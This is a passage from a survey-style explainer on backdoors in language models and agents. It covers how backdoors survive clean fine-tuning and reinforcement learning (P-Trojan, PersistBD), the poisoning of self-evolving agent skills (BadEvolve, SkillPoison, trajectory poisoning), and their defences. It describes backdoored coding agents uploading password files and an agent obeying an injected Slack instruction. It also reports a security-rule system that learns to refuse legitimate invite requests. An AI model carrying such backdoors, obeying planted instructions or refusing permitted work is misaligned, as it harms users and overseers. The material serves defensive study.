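To make a backdoor last, Guo and colleagues looked for parts of the network that later training changes little. They used the same Fisher measure as EWC to pick 200 neurons important for task 1. Over the next four tasks, the weights of these neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for random neurons. An attacker can therefore hide a backdoor in weights that the network needs for its ordinary tasks.

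The Latent Task Backdoor does this. The attacker controls the entire training of one task, including the loss function:

latent loss = loss on triggered examples + max(0, loss on clean examples − ε)

The second term drops to zero once the network does well enough on clean data, and training then concentrates on the trigger. The attacker also adjusts the selected neurons' weights directly. The developer trains all other tasks normally and might, for example, have downloaded the attacker's weights as a starting point.

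The Blind Task Backdoor requires a different kind of access. The attacker slips altered code into a public machine-learning library and never sees the developer's data. During training, the code creates triggered examples and changes how the loss is computed:

blind loss = loss on clean examples + λ × loss on triggered examples

It also limits how much the loss on earlier tasks can rise. The altered code runs during every task and can keep reinforcing the backdoor, so the backdoor's persistence is weak evidence that it would survive clean training.

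| Backdoor | What the attacker controls | Later training | Average success over five tasks (LwF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data for one task | Clean | 75% |
| Latent Task | All training for one task | Clean | 90% |
| Blind Task | The code that computes the loss | Uses the altered code | 92% |

Guo and colleagues tried the latent backdoor on 36 combinations of network, dataset and continual-learning method, and its success rate ranged from 82% to 95%. It typically lowered the network's accuracy by about four or five percentage points, which a developer might notice if they had a clean network for comparison. The backdoor still worked 82% to 86% of the time when the trigger was an orange ball in the scene. They also ran one test on text, in which the language model BERT sorted newsgroup messages over ten tasks. The success rate averaged 93% and fell to 85% by the last task.

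Two existing defences reduced the latent backdoor's success rate only from 90% to 89.5% and 88%. But for these tests, Guo and colleagues had added terms to the loss to evade each defence, which an attacker who can only supply data can't do. Their results therefore apply to developers who use someone else's weights or training code, and don't show that poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor this durable.

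### From small classifiers to large agents

The problem with test data probably carries over to agents. If one contractor supplies all the examples for an app's adapter, a test set drawn from those examples will share their faults. Testing on data from a separate source and keeping the previous weights are sensible precautions for a model of any size.

The difficulty of checking old tasks carries over only partly to agents. A company that updates a large pretrained agent can run public benchmarks and its own older tests after each update, as Cursor does with its test suite, even if it never had the original training data. An attacker would have to damage something nobody tests, such as the agent's habit of asking before it deletes a file. Such damage could also look like the ordinary forgetting that Riemer and colleagues measured after clean fine-tuning.

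The accuracy figures shouldn't be applied to large agents. Pawlak and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network was only 30.6% accurate on its earlier tasks even without an attack, so it was already forgetting heavily. A large pretrained model starts with much broader knowledge, which one small update may disturb less. The attack also has to corrupt nearly all of a task's data, which rules it out against a service with as many users as Cursor's. It is still possible against a small adapter whose data comes from one supplier, where poor-quality screenshots would be the nearest equivalent of the blurred pictures.

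Keeping a separate adapter for each app prevents an update to one app from damaging another, but it can also preserve a backdoor. In *BadGCL* (2026), a study of models that classify items in networks of linked data, one method gave each task its own isolated parameters. A backdoor planted in the first task still worked 100% of the time after all the later tasks, because training on them never changed the parameters that contained it. Replay and frozen weights can also help preserve backdoors in language models, according to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025).

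## Whether a language model's backdoor survives later training

A developer who keeps training a language model on clean data will usually weaken a backdoor but can't count on removing it. In recent experiments, clean training nearly eliminated some backdoors, left others working a fifth of the time, and barely affected some that the attacker had designed to last. Guo and colleagues saw a similar difference between ordinary and specially built backdoors in small image classifiers. In most of the language-model experiments, the attacker publishes a backdoored model and the developer unknowingly trains it further.

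### What one clean training step does

Let L_b be the backdoor loss, −log P(attacker's output | input with the trigger). It is near zero when the backdoor works reliably. Let G_b be the gradient of that loss, G_c the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data, and η the step size. By the same approximation as for VIBMA, a small clean training step from weights θ to θ − ηG_c gives

L_b(θ − ηG_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η × (G_b · G_c)

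Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, meaning they point in broadly the same direction, and weakens it if the product is negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, G_b is (2, 1), and the step size is 0.01. The backdoor loss starts at 0.10, so the model initially produces the attacker's output about 90% of the time.

- **Aligned:** if G_c = (1, 2), the dot product is 4. One step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.04, to 0.06, and the probability rises to 94%.
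- **Opposed:** if G_c = (−2, 1), the dot product is −3. One step raises the loss by 0.03, to 0.13, and the probability falls to 88%. If the gradients stayed the same, 100 such steps would bring the loss to 3.1 and the probability to under 5%.

Clean data can weaken a backdoor even if it doesn't contain the trigger. To the model, a file with the trigger is almost the same input as the file without it, so training that makes the normal next command more likely after the ordinary file will tend to make it more likely after the triggered file too, and the malicious command less likely.

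As with VIBMA, the formula is reliable only for small steps. The developer can't use it as a test either, because computing G_b requires knowing the trigger and the attacker's output.

### A trigger chosen to survive

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* presents P-Trojan, a backdoor attack designed to survive later fine-tuning. The attacker chooses trigger words that make the gradient of the backdoor task as similar as possible to that of an ordinary task, then plants the backdoor by normal fine-tuning. If the two gradients stay aligned, a user who later trains the model on the ordinary task also reinforces the backdoor.

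The experiments used three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their ordinary task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer. The attacker trained each model before publishing it, using 2,000 poisoned examples and a poison rate of 40%. The user then trained it on clean film reviews, which is the most direct clean-up possible without knowing the trigger. The table gives attack success at release and after this clean-up.

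| Backdoor | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trigger of rare words | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Trigger chosen only to work well at release | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The user next trained the models on maths problems and programming tasks. P-Trojan still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. The success rate of triggers chosen only to work well at release fell to between 15% and 29%, so a backdoor that works well at release may not last. The edited models' rate stayed at 51% to 55%. Their backdoors were less effective from the start but lasted without deliberate gradient alignment, so alignment can't be the only thing that makes a backdoor durable.

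Reversing the order of the two training stages made almost no difference to P-Trojan, which ended at 98%. It also survived when the attacker attached it to maths problems instead of film reviews.

### Replay and freezing protected the backdoor

The near-perfect result on the 1.5-billion-parameter model depended on how the user trained it. In the maths and programming stage, the user mixed in 2,000 clean film reviews so that the model would not forget how to classify them. Without this replay, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%. In a third version of the stage, the user froze part of the model's weights instead of using replay.

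| Training on maths and code | Attack success | Film reviews | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Protecting the old skill also protected the backdoor attached to it. Replaying old reviews preserved the backdoor even though the reviews contained no poison. This was apparently because the attacker had aligned the backdoor with the review task, so each replayed review pushed the weights in a direction that suited both. Freezing weights preserved the backdoor more directly but also stopped the model from learning to program.

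The paper suggests that methods for preventing forgetting generally preserve backdoors, but this comparison covers only P-Trojan on one model. Replay could well have the opposite effect on a plain backdoor. Clean film reviews reduced the plain trigger from 46% to 0% on the same model, and replaying them would presumably keep suppressing it. A developer therefore can't tell in advance whether replay will help or harm, because that depends on how the attacker built the backdoor.

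### Why a similarity of 0.20 was not enough

The attack's rationale does not fully explain the results on the smallest model. The plain trigger's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean task's gradient, compared with 0.60 for P-Trojan. The paper describes the 0.20 as a conflict between the two tasks, but the value is positive, so by the first-order formula clean training should have slightly strengthened the plain backdoor. Instead, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%.

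One likely reason is that the attack, to save computation, measures the similarity of gradients with respect to the embeddings in the model's final layer instead of the weights. These embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token just before the model predicts the next one. Training changes the weights, and two gradients that agree at the last layer can disagree in earlier layers. The paper's proof relates the two kinds of gradient by a single constant, which is a strong simplification.

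The size of the change matters too. The paper's own bound on the backdoor loss after later training has a second term:

loss after ≤ loss before + (β/2) × d² − k × d × s

Here d is the distance the weights move, s the gradient similarity, β a limit on how sharply the loss can curve, and k a constant. The last term grows in proportion to the distance and the middle term with its square, so the middle term outweighs the last if the weights move far enough. With β and k both set to 1 for illustration, the bound rules out a rise in the loss only while d is below 2s, which is 0.4 for a similarity of 0.20 and 1.2 for 0.60. Weak alignment can therefore protect a backdoor against a small update but fail against a large one. For the same reason, even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee survival, although the paper says it does.

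The attacker chooses the trigger on the model as it was before poisoning, and the gradients may also have changed once the backdoor was in place. Zhan and colleagues found that the clean and backdoor gradients opposed each other in all three coding models they tested that already had a plain backdoor. If the same was true of the film-review models, it would explain why the plain trigger faded.

### Clean training on software agents

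Zhan and colleagues ran the test most relevant to agents. The attacker published a coding model with a backdoor that made it upload a file of passwords and keys when a certain comment appeared in the code. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean traces of successful software repairs, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 repair tasks. The attacker knew what kind of agent the developer was building but had none of the developer's data.

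The researchers tested each model on 100 partly completed traces that contained the trigger, and counted how often the model's next action was the exact upload command. Before the developer's training, the model with the plain backdoor produced that command every time.

| Model | Backdoor | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Plain | 8% | 7% |
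| 3 billion parameters | PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | Plain | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters | PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | Plain | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion parameters | PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in the plain backdoor's success rate. On the 7-billion-parameter model, when the trigger came at the first possible point in the session, the plain backdoor worked in 2 of 100 cases after all the training. That could still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each encounter independently had a 2% chance of success, the attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 encounters.

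PersistBD is an extra round of training that the attacker gives the backdoored model before publishing it. It aims to make the attacker's output more certain when the trigger is present, align the backdoor with clean training, and keep the model's ordinary behaviour intact. Since the attacker doesn't have the developer's data, they use other repair traces instead.

#### Strength and alignment

Zhan and colleagues attribute a backdoor's persistence to two properties of the released model. The first is strength, defined as −log of the backdoor loss. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PersistBD raised strength from 10.9 to 14.3. Roughly speaking, the chance that a triggered model would do something other than the attacker's command fell from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. No ordinary test could distinguish the two backdoors, but later training must weaken the stronger one more before it stops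 working.

The second property is alignment, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. PersistBD raised it from negative to slightly positive on all three models.

To separate the effects of alignment and strength, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model. When alignment stayed near zero and strength varied, attack success after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% to 95%. When strength was similar, the backdoor generally lasted longer in variants with higher alignment. The researchers measured alignment on the developer's actual training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

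Strength and alignment don't fully predict whether a backdoor survives. After PersistBD, the 30-billion-parameter model had the highest strength and alignment of the three, yet its backdoor worked only half as often after clean fine-tuning as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model. Differences in size and design may make the measures hard to compare across models. All three backdoors also became less effective despite a positive alignment at the start, which again suggests that a measurement taken before training is of little use for predicting the later steps.

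P-Trojan did much less well on these agents than on film reviews. In an earlier version of the experiment, its trigger still worked 52% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 40% for the plain backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. Combining P-Trojan with PersistBD gave 100%. P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence on film reviews probably doesn't carry over to most agents, because an agent has to produce an exact command in the middle of a long session, while a film-review classifier has only a few possible answers.

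### Why reinforcement learning left the remainder alone

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks provides little training signal against a backdoor. The training tasks don't contain the trigger, so the model never makes the malicious call and never gets a low score for it. The backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' web and tool agents also survived this kind of training.

The amount of training may matter as much as its type. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning stage had 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005, while the reinforcement learning stage had 150 updates at a peak rate of 0.0000005. Multiplying the number of updates by the rate gives a rough limit on how far each weight could move, and this limit is about 2,000 times smaller for the reinforcement learning stage. The experiment shows that a backdoor survives a short round of reinforcement learning at a low learning rate. Much longer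 training might weaken the backdoor or strengthen it.

When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the session, attack success rose during reinforcement learning in two cases, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. Each figure comes from one training run and 100 test inputs, so these increases could be due to chance.

### A poisoned model that a buyer might reject

The attacker also has to get someone to use the model. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard software repair test. It solved 6.7% after the attacker planted the plain backdoor and 5.3% after the attacker used PersistBD. A buyer who ran the same test on the original model and the attacker's version would immediately notice the drop.

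The developer's clean training did not repair the damage, as both versions still solved under 6% of the tasks afterwards. Without an unpoisoned model trained in the same way, it's hard to say whether the poison or the training recipe caused the damage. Results from the smaller models don't resolve this, because those models solved no tasks before training and improved with it.

This weakness may be fixable. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two newer coding models and then gave them a short round of reinforcement learning before release. Planting the backdoor cut the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a test of command-line tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 35.6%, above the original model's score. On software repair, the score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and then recovered to 40.9%. Meanwhile, the attack's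 success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%.

The paper's claim that this recovers most or all of the lost performance is less convincing for its 9-billion-parameter model. That model's repair score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was 47.3% after 22 steps. The score came close to the original, at 57.9% against 59.2%, only when the researchers left out tasks that ran out of time. A careful buyer could notice a seven-point drop, but many would attribute it to normal variation between model versions, especially if the publisher advertised the new version as better at something else.

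### Why studies disagree about clean training

Estimates of how much of a backdoor clean training removes range from almost all to none. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the experiments.

#### How the backdoor was planted

How long a backdoor survives later training depends partly on how strong it is at release and partly on how the poisoned data was mixed with clean data. Souly and colleagues trained the same language-switching backdoor into Pythia using different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches. Every version of the backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds during further pretraining on clean data. There were too few versions to tell which features of the mixture mattered.

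*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a much larger effect. Its poisoned documents taught a model to run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared. After a 4-billion-parameter agent had gone through all its later training, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test requests if the documents had stated this rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, but on only 3.2% if they had shown example conversations instead. This may be because clean training replaces the model's conversational habits more easily than its factual beliefs.

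In that study, the attack success rate was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Clean fine-tuning raised it to 92.0%, and later preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. These figures count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so they are not comparable with Zhan and colleagues' single-attempt figures.

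#### What the clean data contains

Further training on the same clean data may do little to remove a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the same traces for another 3,100 updates, the plain backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, a similar amount of training on new traces reduced it to 2%. This fits the first-order formula, because a model that has already learned its examples well has a small clean gradient, which hardly weakens the backdoor. The new traces, unlike the old ones, came from failed repairs, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

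A backdoor can look more durable when the attacker's data overlaps with the developer's. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the data for planting the backdoor, clean training and testing came partly from the same tasks. The plain backdoor kept 40% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate.

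Clean data weakens a backdoor most when it directly contradicts the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched from English to German when a prompt contained a trigger, then trained them further to answer German questions in English. A hundred of these further examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. None contained the trigger, but choosing them required knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do. Developers can guess some likely targets, such as compliance with harmful requests, but not every command an attacker might plant in an agent.

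Clarke and colleagues found the opposite effect when clean data resembling the poison was in the same training run. They did not test clean data added in a later update. Even if clean examples erode a backdoor when added later, mixing them with a suspicious batch may not be as safe.

#### How long and how hard the developer trains

When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned ones there were. Clean pretraining reduced attack success more slowly. In one test, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much data as the last.

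A higher learning rate removes a backdoor faster but can ruin the model. *When the World Lies* (2026) studied a backdoor in a model that predicts how a simulated environment responds to actions, which a controller then uses to learn a task. After gentle training on clean data, the controller scored 952 normally and 17 with the trigger. At 30 times the learning rate, it scored 648 and 670, so the trigger no longer had any effect. But the same treatment reduced the score with an unpoisoned model from 957 to 156. Language models may tolerate high learning rates better or worse, but developers normally choose gentle settings to avoid forgetting, which also helps backdoors survive.

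#### Where the trigger appears

Whether a backdoor appears to survive later training can depend on where the test places the trigger. After clean fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' plain backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked 20% of the time when the trigger appeared at a random point in the session, but 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. For PersistBD, the figures were 74% and 34%. In the version with overlapping data, however, the plain backdoor worked more often with the early trigger (51%) than with the randomly placed one (40%), so neither position consistently gives the lower rate.

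Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the kind of trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the triggers that succeeded 92.7% of the time were file paths, ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. A string of rare characters placed in the material the agent read succeeded 10.5% of the time. Testing only the rare string would have suggested that later training had nearly solved the problem.

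### Judging whether a clean-up has worked

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of a backdoor remains, and clean training may improve the model's ordinary behaviour without removing the backdoor. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related problem in models that had learned to misbehave broadly from bad examples of a narrow kind. Later training on helpful and harmless answers reduced the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it could still return when a prompt contained cues from the original bad data. One model whose training data was 10% insecure code showed no misbehaviour in the standard test but some when the prompt had a coding cue.

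## Agents that learn by writing their own skills

Some agents learn from experience without changing their weights. After a batch of tasks, a language model condenses the traces into written instructions or code, called skills, and the agent loads the relevant ones in later runs. Developers can read these skills, but several studies from 2026 show that outsiders can still plant backdoors in them, often with very few poisoned examples and only an ordinary user's access.

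### From one run to a stored skill

These systems usually have two parts, both built on language models. A solver does the tasks, and an evolver reads the resulting traces and edits the skills. If S is the current set of skills and H is a batch of traces with their outcomes, one update is

S_new = Evolve(S, H)

This is like a training step, except that it changes text instead of weights. An attacker who can influence H can influence the new skills without write access to them.

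Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, give an example that covers the whole path:

1. A user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes). The hook sends the project's local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team server. The user also asks the agent to save the hook as the standard.
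2. The evolver turns the trace of this run into a skill for setting up hooks.
3. Many tasks later, in a new session, somebody asks for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent loads the skill.
4. The agent writes a hook that sends the settings file to the outside server. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

An outsider has to act only in step 1, by submitting the task. In other systems, the outsider might instead plant text in a file or web page that the agent reads during the run, supply the reference answer that decides whether the run succeeded, or publish a skill in a shared library. The person who makes the request in step 3 may have no part in the attack.

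Mao and colleagues tested four agents with six ways of writing skills, in 21 combinations. Half of the 18 tasks the agents learned from were malicious. The agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, and in 15 they caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. All four agents ran on the same underlying model, so the proportions might differ with another model.

### A backdoor planted by an ordinary user

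*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, August 2026) studies an attacker who can only submit requests and read the replies. This attacker can't see or edit the skills or the traces, or choose which traces the evolver reads. The attacker's requests lead the agent to perform an extra action and to state a general rule for when to perform it. The same rule then appears in traces of many different tasks, and the evolver writes it into the skill as if it were a useful procedure.

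In the paper's example, a spreadsheet agent makes the edit a user asked for and also replaces the payment account on the invoice. The experiments planted harmless actions instead, such as adding an identifier to an answer or writing a value into a cell.

They attacked Trace2Skill, which merges lessons from many traces at once, and *SkillOpt* (2026), which tries out each proposed edit on held-out tasks and keeps it only if the score improves. Each attack used one batch of 40 traces, 20 of them with the trigger. They then tested the agent on new tasks that did not state the rule, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task correctly. The table gives averages over three sets of tasks with the default model, Qwen3-VL-235B.

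| Measure | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean performance, no attack | 47.2% | 50.6% |
| Clean performance after the attack | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| Triggered tasks completed correctly | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| Attack success rate | 45.6% | 51.1% |

The success rates are moderate only because the agent failed about half of its tasks anyway. When it completed a triggered task, it also performed the planted action 91% of the time with SkillOpt and 98% with Trace2Skill. Inserting the rule directly into the skill gave a success rate of 51.7%, so write access to the skill would have helped the attacker little.

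Luo, Wang and Shu conclude that stronger models amplify the attack, since its success rate rose to about 70% with GPT-5.5. An attack only counts as successful if the agent completes its task, and most of the increase comes from GPT-5.5 completing more tasks, but the stronger model still offered no protection. Models trained to flag unsafe content didn't reliably help either. They lowered the success rate by 10.6 points for one model and raised it by 3.9 for another.

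Only five triggered traces among the 40 gave a success rate of 39.4% on SkillOpt. Twenty gave 51.7%, and making all 40 triggered lowered it to 37.8%, perhaps because the evolver no longer saw any ordinary tasks in which the agent left out the planted action. (The same setting with 20 triggered traces gave 45.6% in the main test, so differences of about six points may be chance.)

These experiments did not mix the attacker's traces with other users' ordinary traces, the way a shared service would. Mixing them could make the rule look less like a general lesson.

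### BadEvolve

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more reliable attack called BadEvolve. The attacker adds tasks to the set an agent learns from, and writes the instruction and reference answer for each one. The attacker knows which skill-learning framework the victim uses and has the clean learning tasks and a set of validation tasks, but can't see the victim's skills or traces. BadEvolve runs its own copy of the agent and uses a language model to revise the wording of the poisoned tasks over five rounds.

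To decide what to revise, BadEvolve breaks the attack into four stages:

attack success = P(induction) × P(activation | induction) × P(following | activation) × P(effect | following)

Induction means that the evolver writes the rule into a skill, and activation means that the agent loads that skill. Following means that the agent obeys the rule, and effect means that the attacker gets the intended result. In one case, the evolver wrote the rule into a skill in only 40% of runs, but whenever it did, the agent loaded the skill and followed the rule. New wording raised induction to 80% and the attack's success rate from 40% to 79.5%.

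The main experiments used the model Kimi-K2.5 and added 20 poisoned tasks to 40 or 50 clean ones. Here an attack counted as successful if the planted action appeared, whether or not the agent's answer was correct. The table averages the results over three sets of tasks and includes Lin and colleagues' own test of the August attack.

| Framework | How the skills change | Success, August attack | Success, BadEvolve | Clean performance, no attack | Clean performance, BadEvolve |
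|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill | Merges lessons from many traces | 30.7% | 76.8% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| SkillGrad | Accepts every change | 10.5% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| SkillOpt | Accepts a change if the held-out score does not fall | 59.2% | 84.0% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| A-Evolve | Keeps several skills, which the agent loads on demand | 50.1% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The August attack did worse here than in the original tests with Kimi-K2.5, where it reached 66.7% on SkillOpt and 60.6% on Trace2Skill even under a stricter measure of success. The extra clean tasks may have weakened the attack, but one of the three task sets was also different.

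Each result is an average over only three runs, and a run's outcome can vary greatly depending on whether the evolver writes down the rule. For example, BadEvolve reports 66.7% for SkillOpt on questions about Wikipedia tables, which is the average that two fully successful runs and one complete failure would give.

BadEvolve's attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model, unlike VIBMA's. In tests with two frameworks, BadEvolve still succeeded 84.6% of the time on average when it tuned its tasks on a different model from the victim's.

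Lin and colleagues also planted rules that made agents give wrong answers. Such rules are harder to plant because evolvers try to keep whatever produces right answers, but the attacker supplied false reference answers for the poisoned tasks. With A-Evolve, the trigger made 80.0% of otherwise correct answers to the Wikipedia questions wrong, compared with 54.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Kimi-K2.5. Clean performance changed by at most 0.2 points.

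### Why the held-out gate did not help

SkillOpt's gate gave no visible protection. BadEvolve succeeded 84.0% of the time against SkillOpt and 83.2% against SkillGrad, which accepts every change. The August attack did far better against SkillOpt. The frameworks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. Measuring that would require running SkillOpt with the gate switched off.

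The result is unsurprising because the held-out tasks don't contain the trigger. The attacker in this study also had access to the validation tasks that the gate used.

The gate did stop the planted rule in one of five runs with the same poisoned tasks, apparently because the rule came bundled with other edits that lowered the score. SkillOpt's step for ranking proposed edits was initially a bigger obstacle. It often dropped the rule for having "no impact on answer correctness", until BadEvolve found wording that made the rule look relevant.

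The original *SkillOpt* paper requires an edit to raise the score. That would block an edit that contained only the planted rule, but a rule combined with a useful edit would still get through. (Two papers from 2026 describe systems called SkillOpt, and Lin and colleagues cite the other one.)

Small held-out sets also make these gates noisy. Suppose that, on a set of 40 tasks, an edit lets the agent solve three it used to fail but makes it fail two it used to solve. The score rises by 2.5 points, so the gate accepts the edit. If the edit had no effect and each of the five changes were a coin toss, at least three would be improvements half the time. *SAGE* (2026) proposes accepting an edit only when the task-by-task evidence is unlikely to be due to chance. This would keep out useless edits, but it would still accept a useful edit that contains a backdoor.

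Checking the content of each skill may work better. In a defence by Mao and colleagues, one model looks for unsafe passages in a new skill and another deletes or narrows them. The agent also stops using skills that have led to harm. In new sessions, the defence reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0% on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, though the agent also completed somewhat fewer harmless tasks. The unsafe skills in that study had no secret trigger, so a planted rule that resembled routine record-keeping might be harder to catch.

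### A correct lesson without its conditions

A skill can also do harm by applying a true lesson too widely. For example, an agent comparing pairs of sentences might find several times that two sentences with the same words mean the same thing. If the evolver records this as a general rule, the agent will also treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as equivalent.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) turned this into an attack. The attacker chooses which successful traces the evolver learns from and attaches notes explaining the success, but can't alter the traces. With 15 traces and Trace2Skill, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 3.8% on a test of recognising paraphrases and from 92% to 13% on a test of logical inference. With five traces, the two scores fell to 64.3% and 44%. The programming score fell less, from 53.6% to 36.0% with 15 traces.

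The paper describes this as poisoning through successful experiences, without any malicious trace, but the attacker's notes were essential. In a test with AutoSkill, another framework, the attack reduced accuracy on logical inference from 94% to 24%. When the researchers left out the notes, accuracy was 96%. Leaving out the step that spreads the lesson over different kinds of task also prevented the drop. A system that accepts traces from outsiders but not explanatory notes would probably be much safer against this attack.

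Unlike a backdoor, this attack ruins performance on clean inputs, so a gate that tests updates on held-out tasks has a good chance of catching it. Those tasks must include cases where the lesson doesn't apply, such as sentences that use the same words with different meanings.

### A defence that learned to refuse legitimate requests

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, November 2026) describes an attack on SED, a system whose skills are security rules. SED reviews an agent's traces for harmful behaviour and writes rules to prevent it from recurring. In a simulated version of Slack, the agent read text containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and it obeyed. SED correctly judged this to be harmful, but often wrote a rule against adding people in general instead of one against adding them on instructions found in untrusted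 text.

After one such episode, the agent's success on legitimate requests to add or invite people fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50 (36%). In a second batch of runs, it fell to 52%. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and SED blocked all 60 later injection attempts, so testing only the defence's security would not have revealed the drop. Later harmless use raised the success rate to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule.

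The attack works only if the agent follows the original injection. Two of the models tested did so in most attempts, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did. The attack is therefore most dangerous to the agents that most need a defence like SED. SED's judge also sometimes misclassified legitimate actions as harmful, which can produce overly strict rules even without an attacker.

A gate did help here. Before SED saved a rule, a model wrote eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the gate sent the rule back for narrowing if the rule was likely to block them. This raised success on legitimate requests from 52% to 88%. Giving SED a similar but harmless example alongside the attack raised it from 52% to 82%. On another model, the harmless example worked better, raising success from 44% to 72%, while the gate raised it to 60%. A developer can test for this kind of harm without knowing any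 trigger, because it shows up in ordinary requests.

### Poisoned skills and compromised agents

Studies of skill poisoning differ in what they measure. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) distinguishes between poisoning a stored skill and compromising the agent at run time. A skill is poisoned once its text contains the attacker's behaviour, which corresponds to BadEvolve's induction stage. The agent is compromised only if it later loads the skill and carries out the behaviour.

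Even if a permission system blocks the malicious action, the poisoned skill remains in the library and could still work on an agent with wider permissions. A test run without any malicious action doesn't show that the library is clean, because the agent may not have loaded the poisoned skill.

Chen and colleagues measured whether the behaviour got into the skill, but never ran the skill. Their attacker contributed three traces to a batch of 30. In SkillClaw, which pools traces from many users and shares the resulting skills among them, the behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%) with the optional quality checks switched off. In Trace2Skill, it did so in 369 of 600 (61.5%). These rates can't be compared with BadEvolve's, which are based on actions the agent took.

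The attack worked far more often when a batch held more than one poisoned trace. In batches of 30, it succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned trace, 21 with two and all 25 with three. With three in a batch of 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25. As with most backdoors in weights, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share, but here two or three are usually enough because an evolver looks for anything that occurs more than once.

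Chen and colleagues also tried a gate that requires support for a new rule from at least three users whose traces aren't too similar. It blocked all 25 poisoned updates that came from a single source and accepted the one legitimate update they tested. An attacker with several accounts and varied wording might get past it.

### Skills compared with weights

Poisoning a skill generally takes fewer examples than poisoning weights. Two or three traces were enough in SkillClaw and a single episode in SED, compared with 50 to 1,000 examples in most of the fine-tuning experiments. An evolver can copy a rule from a trace in one step, while training builds up the same behaviour through many small changes to the weights.

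A planted rule may also outlast a backdoor in weights. After five further updates on clean traces, the August attack on SkillOpt still succeeded between 42.2% and 46.7% of the time, with no steady decline. But clean fine-tuning removed most of the plain backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding models. Though the tasks were very different, the results may differ because nothing prompts an evolver to delete a sentence that causes no visible problems. Replacing the agent's model removes a backdoor in its weights, but a planted rule remains if the new model uses the same skill.

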